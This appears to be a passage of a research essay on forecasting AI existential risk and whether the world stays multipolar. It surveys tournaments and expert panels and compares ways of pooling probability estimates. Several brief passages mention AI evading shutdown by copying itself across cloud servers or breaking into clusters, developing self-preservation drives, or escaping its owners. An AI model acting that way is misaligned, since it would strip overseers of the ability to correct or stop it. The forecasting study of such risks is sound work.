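The largest debate was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, who went through four stages of discussion. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead them to the same answers. But they didn't converge,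 and at the end the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

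Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could also summarize the other's arguments well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other.

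#### Questions that would change people's minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she'll raise her forecast to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she'll lower it to 0.4%. By the institute's measure, this question is worth 5–10% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question that good.

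But a question can be informative for both groups without bringing their views closer. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether the testing group METR, then called ARC Evals, would find by 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

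The wording of that question was also a problem. A reader pointed out that an AI might avoid shutdown by renting servers from several cloud companies and keeping a copy on each, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people could give different forecasts because they were imagining different tasks.

#### Closer over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group's forecast was about 170 times the sceptics' on the first question but only 1.3 times on this one. Much of the argument about 2100 therefore seems to be about timing. But the second question also included less extreme disasters, so the longer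 horizon doesn't fully explain the narrower gap.

The institute traced the disagreement about 2100 mainly to four issues: when AI will be far more capable than people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. More general differences lay behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

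A forecaster's position on AI risk is a poor guide to their position on multipolarity. Someone who expects vastly superhuman AI soon should think that one actor is more likely to pull ahead. If she also expects governments to respond badly, she should think a treaty is less likely. The first belief lowers her estimate of uncontrolled competition and the second raises it. She might give a 50% chance that nobody dominates and a 90% chance that the rivals then fail to agree on a treaty. A sceptic might give 90% and 50%. Both would put the chance of uncontrolled competition at 45%, even if their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of 170.

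Near-term evidence might also resolve more of the disagreement about multipolarity than it did about extinction. A strictly enforced treaty in 2029, or one developer suddenly getting two years ahead of everyone else, would change most people's forecasts for 2050 a lot. It's harder to think of an event by 2030, short of a disaster, that would change forecasts of extinction by 2100 as much.

### Are some forecasters just less familiar with the arguments?

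*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and found that their answers clustered around two views. One is that future AI will be a tool without its own goals, which people can turn off if it behaves badly. The other is that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

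Most respondents didn't know much of the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

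The relationship is weaker than it appears from those figures. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first.

Field tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. They included a case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. This isn't surprising for a few minutes' reading, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had 80 hours and still ended up at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the disagreement among people who know the arguments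 well, though it may explain why some others haven't formed a view.

Whether people see AI as a tool or an agent could still affect their forecasts of multipolarity, partly by changing what they count. Those who see it as a tool will count governments and companies and ignore the possibility that AI systems merge or escape their owners, while those who see it as an agent may count the AI systems themselves.

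### Unsure people and divided groups

Forecasts can vary because people disagree or because each person is unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated these for LEAP, which had 339 experts at the time. For many questions, the experts gave a range as well as a best guess. The total variation in their forecasts is then

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

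The disagreement term would be zero if all the experts gave the same wide range, and the uncertainty term would be zero if each expert was certain of a different number. Across all the questions that allowed a range, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

The experts disagreed widely on some questions. When Murphy and colleagues asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the probability above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

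The same formula works for a yes-or-no event, where a forecast of *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If half the forecasters on Metaculus gave a singleton 17% and the other half gave it 74%, the ends of the displayed range in early 2025, the average variance within their forecasts would be 0.167 and the variance between them would be 0.081. Disagreement would account for only a third of the total. The two groups would have to be at about 15% and 85% for disagreement to account for half, as in LEAP.

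This calculation is rough, because the real forecasts were spread out both inside and outside that range. But it suggests that a group can look badly divided even when most of the variation comes from people who aren't sure. The CFR survey is consistent with this, since Brandt and Segal report that respondents showed "a high degree of epistemic humility" about their forecasts for 2035.

LEAP's members have also updated their views, though usually not by much. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'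 from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. Nine months of news about AI may have brought the two groups closer together than weeks of debate did in 2023, although they started much closer together this time.

#### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) gives a better idea of what people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, and to say how likely each pace was. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

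Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2% a year if AI progress is slow and 4% if it's rapid. If their overall forecasts still differ, they disagree about the pace of progress. If they agree about the pace but one expects 3% growth from rapid progress and the other 7%, they disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about effects rather than pace. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

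The invented forecasters Eva, Farid and Gita showed the same pattern. Eva and Farid were 20 points apart on the chance of domination only because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress, while Farid and Gita were 28 points apart only because they disagreed about what fast progress would lead to. Real forecasters of multipolarity probably disagree even more about effects than economists do, because economists have data on how electricity and computers affected growth, and nobody has seen what a government does with a two-year lead in superhuman AI.

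Experts' forecasts still depend a lot on the pace of AI progress. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale. This closely resembles the dispute about whether a scare would bring rivals to an agreement.

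### Does expertise help over 25 years?

If nobody can forecast world politics decades ahead, the differences between forecasts may be mostly noise. There is very little evidence on this, but some comes from Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, they asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked about border changes through secession, war or negotiation. They scored the forecasts in 2022.

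| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, experts | 23% | 24% |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, non-experts | 45% | 27% |

Lower scores are better, so expertise helped with forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering behind a bomb follows well-understood principles and the politics behind a new border doesn't. Forecasters may be able to predict proliferation reasonably well from a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it.

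Part of the multipolar question is like proliferation. Building frontier AI takes chips, electricity, money and skilled people, which specialists can track. Other parts are more like the question about borders, such as whether a leader would use its advantage to dominate everyone else, or whether rivals would keep a treaty. So we might trust experts more on how many developers there will be than on whether the world will still be multipolar.

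Tetlock and colleagues openly acknowledge the study's serious limits. It had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. The researchers also chose things that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance.

#### Events that have never happened

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. On average, proliferation experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and everyone else gave it 18%. It didn't happen, so the experts got better scores. If it had happened in the first ten years, the experts would have done worse, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). A singleton has never happened either, so someone who always predicts a multipolar world has a perfect record so far, but that record is weak evidence about what AI will do.

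In these forecasts, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also thought nuclear war was more likely, and the correlation grew from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred. This is only one small sample, but it fits the 2023 collaboration. When there is little evidence about a distant event, people seem to rely on their general views of how the world works.

Some of the long-range disagreement was probably noise. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average of the forecasts with a more complicated method that tries to combine forecasters' private knowledge. The complicated method did better over 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better over 25. One explanation is that forecasters' differences reflected real knowledge over the shorter periods but were mostly random over 25 years.

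Forecasters also made mistakes in adding up risk over time. A 10% chance in every five-year period adds up to 41% over 25 years, but most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower long-range figures than this arithmetic implies. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI will expect the competition to last longer than their own short-term forecast implies.

#### Recent accuracy on AI

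The 2022 tournament offers a more recent test, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, the experts had given an 8.6% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

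Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. There is therefore little reason to trust the experts more. They were further off than the superforecasters about green technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

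The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the tournament's short-run results don't yet help us decide who is right about the long run. A few dozen questions over three years may be too few to tell.

### Who was asked, and what they had to gain

Who participates can create or exaggerate a disagreement. The 0.12% and 20% in the 2023 collaboration come from people recruited *because* they disagreed, so they describe two camps, not the range of expert opinion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred some of the concerned experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. On Metaculus, forecasters choose their own questions, and people without a strong opinion about singletons may well skip that one. If so, the people in the middle are missing, and the site's range is too wide.

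Professional background explains less of the spread than one might expect. In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Karger and colleagues also found much more disagreement within groups than between them. The 29-point age gap in the CFR survey is very large by comparison.

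AI safety researchers may be an exception. In Field's survey, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.6 for people in industry. But the 1.6 probably comes from only seven people, since all nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the survey also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. And people choose to work on AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, so the belief may have led to the job.

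Incentives could distort forecasts too. Experts have a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever they study, and Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to predict too much proliferation. The specialists did, but they overpredicted it less than non-experts. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. The experts' forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen, as we'd expect if specialists tend to think their own field is about to advance quickly.

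The leaders of AI companies have the most obvious stake. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel did. They see unreleased models first, but they also need to raise money, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from inside knowledge. For multipolarity, it's unclear which way their incentives would bias their forecasts. A company benefits from describing a close race if it wants tighter controls on its foreign rivals, but from seeming impossible to catch if it is looking for investors.

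Forecasters also influence each other. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly sensible, because if people you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something. But fifty forecasts from people who read and trust each other therefore contain much less information than fifty independent ones.

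## How should the estimates be combined?

Since forecasters often share evidence and influence each other, much of the work of combining their estimates comes before any averaging:

1. Choose one event and one date.
2. Convert every estimate into a probability of that event, and drop it if the conversion would be mostly guesswork.
3. Group sources that share people or evidence.
4. Pool the groups' probabilities, using a rule that fits the reason they disagree.
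5. Report how far apart the estimates were, as well as the result.

Step 3 can have a larger effect than it seems. If forecasters' errors are equally large and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 59 people who forecast a singleton on Metaculus would be equivalent to about nine independent forecasters if ρ were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, but at 0.5, one new forecaster with independent errors would add more information than another fifty from the same community.

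### Three ways to pool

The **linear pool** is a weighted average of the probabilities:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, forecasts of 2% and 50% combine to 26%.

The **median** is the middle forecast when the forecasts are in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them. The median of 2% and 50% is again 26%. The median of 2%, 50% and 60% is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the lowest forecast were 0.001%.

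The **logarithmic pool** multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, and then rescales:

*p* = ∏*p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ / (∏*p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ + ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ).

For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean is √(1/49 × 1) = 1/7, or odds of 1 to 7, which is a probability of 12.5%.

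So the same two forecasts give either 26% or 12.5%, and the right answer depends on why the forecasters disagree.

#### When one of them is right

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one of whom gives an event a 10% chance and the other 1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. If you think one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, the law of total probability gives ½ × 10% + ½ × 1% = 5.5%.

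The difference can be very important. Say one mechanic thinks your brakes have a 50% chance of failing today, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1%, which might persuade you to drive. But if there's an even chance that the first mechanic is right, the risk is 25%.

The linear pool also has a guarantee. For any set of forecasts, whatever happens,

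Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

If the event with forecasts of 2% and 50% doesn't happen, the squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.25, which average 0.1252. The pooled forecast of 26% has a squared error of 0.0676, which is lower by 0.0576, the variance of the two forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results like this from squared error to a large family of scoring rules. These results guarantee only that the pooled forecast scores at least as well as a randomly picked forecaster would on average. If all the forecasters are badly wrong in the same direction, the pooled forecast will be badly wrong too.

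#### When each of them knows something

The argument for the geometric mean of odds starts from the fact that the linear pool barely distinguishes between confident and extremely confident forecasts. If the person who said 2% changes her forecast to 0.02%, she now thinks the event is a hundredth as likely, but the average only falls from 26% to 25%. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined probability falls from 12.5% to 1.4%. If she has good evidence for her new forecast, the combined probability ought to reflect it.

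The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether we pool before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should triple their odds, so the geometric mean triples too, from 1/7 to 3/7, or 30%. The linear pool gives 40% if the forecasters update first and 51% if we average first.

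This second argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 50% then gave the evidence a 40% chance of appearing, while the forecaster at 2% gave it only 21%. Its appearance is therefore also a reason to trust the first forecaster more. If we increase her weight from 50% to 66% to reflect this, the linear pool gives 51% whether we pool before or after updating on the evidence. The geometric mean of odds avoids the inconsistency by keeping the weights fixed, which ignores what the evidence shows about who was the better forecaster.

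Its other weakness is that it is sensitive to extreme forecasts, even careless ones. A single 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, however many people disagree. The median is safer when the extreme forecasts are probably typing errors or bluster, but using it also means ignoring them when they come from the only well-informed forecaster.

#### Which does better in practice?

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that combines forecasts using log odds and then makes the result more extreme. The method beat several common alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

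The choice of pooling rule can make little difference, though. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the plain average (lower is better). All three gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without this weighting, they scored 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting helped more than changing the pooling rule did.

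The choice of rule matters most when some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, as they often are for human extinction. Estimates of a singleton are much less extreme. In early 2025, Metaculus displayed a range of 17% to 74%. The average of those two endpoints is 45.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 43.3%.

### Should we make the result more extreme?

If ten people each say 60% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons might reasonably say 90%. This is the idea behind extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

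*t*(*p*) = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

which multiplies the log odds by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, 60% becomes 73%.

One of their two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster's error can add at most 10 points but subtract up to 90, so random errors pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

The other reason applies to the median too. A sensible forecaster who knows that she is missing information will hedge by moving her forecast towards 50%. If everybody shrinks their log odds to a fraction *c* of what the full evidence would support, we can undo this by setting *a* to 1/*c*. But if all the forecasters have all the available information, *c* is 1, and so is *a*. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme.

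#### Shared evidence

A coin with an unknown bias shows how much the overlap matters. Imagine that two people both start out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely, and then each sees the coin land heads twice. Each should now give a 75% chance of heads on the next toss. What we should conclude from their two forecasts depends on which tosses they saw:

| What the two people saw | Different tosses in total | Correct probability of heads next |
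|---|---|---|
| Two different tosses each | 4 | 83% |
| One toss in common, and another one each | 3 | 80% |
| The same two tosses | 2 | 75% |

The calculation for the top row is a special case of a model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). Averaging the two forecasts counts the starting assumption twice, which leaves the result too close to that assumption. Extremizing removes the double counting. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared evidence tends to reduce the correction needed, and can even make it right to move the average back *towards* the starting assumption.

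People who forecast a multipolar future share most of their evidence. They can all read Bostrom and Hanson, they see the same news about chips and treaties, and those on Metaculus can usually see the community forecast before they answer. Extremizing helped little even on the 847 ordinary Metaculus questions. An exponent of 2.5 improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.116 to 0.115, but somewhat worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

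#### More extreme than what?

Baron and colleagues measure extremeness from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues measure it from the probability that everyone would give without any special evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so by the second measure a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it's closer to 50%.

Nobody knows the equivalent of Phoenix's 10% for a singleton. The starting chance could be 50%, for lack of any data, or much lower, because there has never been a singleton. Metaculus's forecast implies a 67% chance of no singleton by 2050 if transformative AI arrives. With a modest exponent of 1.5, measuring from 50% raises this to 74%, while measuring from a 90% starting chance of no singleton lowers it to 49%. With an exponent of 2.5, the results are 85% and 18%.

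It's better not to extremize here. For geopolitical forecasts, researchers can choose the exponent and the starting point by checking what would have worked on hundreds of resolved questions. There are no resolved questions about whether a world with transformative AI is multipolar, so both numbers would be arbitrary.

### Pooling a list of scenarios

Pooling estimates is harder when people divide 100% among several scenarios. Karim and Lena both give a 50% chance to competition without binding rules, but Karim thinks the most likely alternative is a singleton, and Lena thinks it's a treaty.

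| | Singleton | Treaty | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Lena | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

To get the last row, we take the geometric mean of each column. This gives √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for the singleton, the same for the treaty, and 0.5 for competition. These add up to 0.8, so we divide each by 0.8. Competition ends up at 62.5%, although both people gave it 50%.

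If we merge the singleton and the treaty into "anything else" *before* pooling, Karim and Lena both say 50–50, and the logarithmic pool also gives 50%. So its result depends on whether we merge before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool lowers the probability of scenarios that people disagree about, and rescaling then shifts most of the lost probability to the scenarios they agree on.

The linear pool doesn't have this problem, because the average of two sums is the sum of the two averages:

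½[(0.45 + 0.05) + (0.05 + 0.45)] = ½(0.45 + 0.05) + ½(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.5.

The same is true for any number of people and scenarios, as long as each person's weight is the same for every scenario.

Medians fail in a different way, because they may not add up to 100%. If Mateo joins and gives 10%, 10% and 80%, the medians are 10% for a singleton, 10% for a treaty and 50% for competition, which add up to only 70%. Rescaling them to 100% raises competition to 71%, but merging the singleton and treaty scenarios before taking medians leaves it at 50%.

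Unlike partition dependence, in which the list of outcomes changes people's answers, this effect comes only from the arithmetic. Anyone using the logarithmic pool or the median to estimate the chance of a multipolar future should first reduce each person's list to two entries, "multipolar" and "not multipolar", and pool those.

### Should some forecasters count for more?

Giving better forecasters more weight seems like an obvious step, and the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to do it. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give a range for each question. Experts get a high weight if their ranges on the seed questions are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as they should. Those who are too badly calibrated get no weight.

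In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies by scoring the experts on some of the seed questions and checking the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Most of the benefit came from narrower ranges, however, and equal weights did better on calibration alone.

For a multipolar future, seed questions could cover chip production, the gap between American and Chinese models, or new treaties. They would only help if people who answer them well are also good at predicting the 2050s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy over the first few years had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. If skill at the seed questions is unrelated to skill at the long-run question, weighting people by it would reduce the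 effective sample size without making the combined estimate more accurate.

Another general reason to keep the weights modest is that complex models need a lot of training data, which human experts rarely supply. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities (2012)* makes this point and reports the prevailing view that simple averages usually do better. Consistent with this, a plain average slightly beat a more complicated method on the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored.

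#### Asking what other people will say

Another method needs no track record. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and their guess at how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, even though it loses. Across 490 questions, this method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

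The method works when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, and knows that the majority doesn't know it. Nobody knows whether the world will be multipolar in 2050 in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. A few people may have inside information, such as how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. But people with an eccentric theory would also know that most others reject it, and the method would wrongly reward them.

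For now, the best default is to give each independent group equal weight. Within each group, giving more weight to recent forecasts also makes sense, because weighting by recency did well on Metaculus's resolved questions and doesn't require judging who is wiser.

### Workshops or crowds?

We could ask experts to reach a view together instead of combining their forecasts with a formula. A Delphi exercise is a traditional way to do this. Experts usually answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

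RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi workshop's and an online crowd's predictions of when China would be able to make its own advanced lithography machines. These machines print circuits onto silicon and limit how many AI chips China can produce. According to ThinkTankWeekly, a site that summarizes think-tank reports, the two groups named similar factors, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate.

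The crowd's forecasts are public. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 37% chance that before 2026 a Chinese organization would produce an immersion DUV machine, an older type, that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. In the initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), it gave a 45% chance that before 2030 a Chinese organization would produce an EUV machine, the most advanced type, that could process at least 90 wafers an hour.

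Only the first deadline has passed. China's best immersion machine in 2025 seems to have been a prototype, and prototypes didn't count, so the crowd's 37% gets a Brier score of 0.14. A group that said 30% would have scored 0.09. That difference is small and, on one question, could easily be luck. The site also told participants that neither question would count towards their scores, so the crowd had less reason than usual to be careful. RAND's comparison is therefore very weak evidence that workshops beat crowds.

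A third method gives a very different answer about the 2030 deadline. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, bases its estimates on the history of ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines. ASML and its customers took 23 years to go from starting commercial development to mass production. Adding 23 years to the start of China's own programme, either 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. Comparing China's prototype with ASML's early machines gives 2037 to 2039. By this reasoning, any forecast of success in the 2020s needs a strong justification, and 45% before 2030 looks far too high.

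But the two forecasts are about different milestones. The crowd was asked about producing a machine *capable* of high-volume manufacturing. The AI Futures Project asked when chipmakers would use such machines in large-scale commercial production, which can come years later. It calls the crowd forecasts useful but sensitive to wording. Combining the crowd's 45% with a lower number from the ASML comparison would mix the two milestones under any pooling rule.

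### When opinion has two peaks

An average is most misleading when forecasters split into two camps. If half of them give a singleton a 17% chance and the other half give it 74%, the average is 45.5%, which nobody believes. The average is still the right probability to use for a bet if each camp is equally likely to have the right probability. But a reader who sees only the average will assume that most forecasters think the odds are about even.

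That reader will also be surprised by how far the forecast moves if evidence settles the argument between the camps. It will move to about 17% or 74%, whereas a group that had agreed on 45.5% might hardly react to the same evidence. So we should report the mixture itself, giving each camp's size and typical forecast.

It's even better to find the step on which the camps disagree. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two peaks in the CFR survey come from different views about whether frontier AI will stay expensive. Suppose both camps think that capability has a 20% chance of spreading widely by 2035 if it stays expensive and an 80% chance if it becomes cheap. One camp gives a 90% chance that it stays expensive, and the other gives 10%. Their forecasts of wide diffusion are

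0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74%.

The average estimate is 50%, but it is less useful than knowing why the two camps disagree. They would agree if they knew how much it will cost to train a frontier model, so a reader can track that cost and update their estimate without waiting until 2035.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried something similar in 2020. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes its three scenarios for the AI industry and American–Chinese tensions: a tense balance, a calmer world with a growing global industry, and a breakdown of globalization in which AI becomes increasingly national. Crowds are good at specific, near-term questions but poor at ones this large, so CSET broke the scenarios down into things its 1,000 forecasters could predict, such as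 the level of US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. The preliminary results favoured two outcomes, both with rising tensions and more military spending on AI research. The method's weakness is that someone still has to judge how strongly each indicator points to each scenario.

#### A trap in pooling the steps

Pooling the estimates for each step separately and then multiplying can give an answer that none of the forecasters would accept. The two imaginary forecasters from earlier both gave North Korea an 18% chance of getting nuclear weapons. One gave the country a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it survived, while the other gave it 90% and 20%. Averaging their estimates gives 55% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives 30%, well above the 18% they both forecast.

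To get back to 18%, we have to weight each person's second answer by their first. The forecaster who gave the country a 90% chance of surviving should count four and a half times as much as the other in the estimate of what happens if it survives. The pooled second answer is then (0.2 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%) ÷ 1.1, or 33%, and multiplying that by the average survival estimate of 55% gives 18%.

The better answer depends on what each forecaster is likely to be right about. If one probably understands the whole subject and the other doesn't, we should use 18%. If one might be right about the country's survival and the other about its weapons programme, 30% is more sensible, because pessimism about one step tells us little about the other. The choice matters less for Ivan and Julia, who disagreed about domination, agreement and duration, because averaging their overall forecasts gives 31% and multiplying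 their average answers for the three steps gives 28%.

### Applying this to the published estimates

We now apply the procedure to a multipolar future. The event with the best direct evidence is that the world is *not* a singleton in 2050, assuming transformative AI has arrived. Step 2 excludes most of the published figures.

| Estimate | Can we use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, singleton, 33% in November 2025 | Yes, as 67% for no singleton | Right event and date |
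| Metaculus, singleton, 50% in early 2025 | No | The same community has since updated it |
| Metaculus, one company dominates, 3% | No | Covers only one route to a singleton |
| Metaculus, US–China treaty by 2035, 25% or 40% | Only to estimate the chance of a treaty | Includes treaties that merely monitor AI |
| *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, 64% | No | Allows a multipolar world later on, and closes in 2300 |
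| Brandt and Segal, both sliders | No | Positions on a scale for 2035, with no place for a singleton |
| Emerj, 58% fragment | No | Share of answers, without a date |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 34% and 16% | No | Assumes an existential catastrophe |
| Scott Alexander, 40% for a pause | No | One person, and no fixed date |
| Longterm Wiki, 20–30% | No | Names no forecasters |

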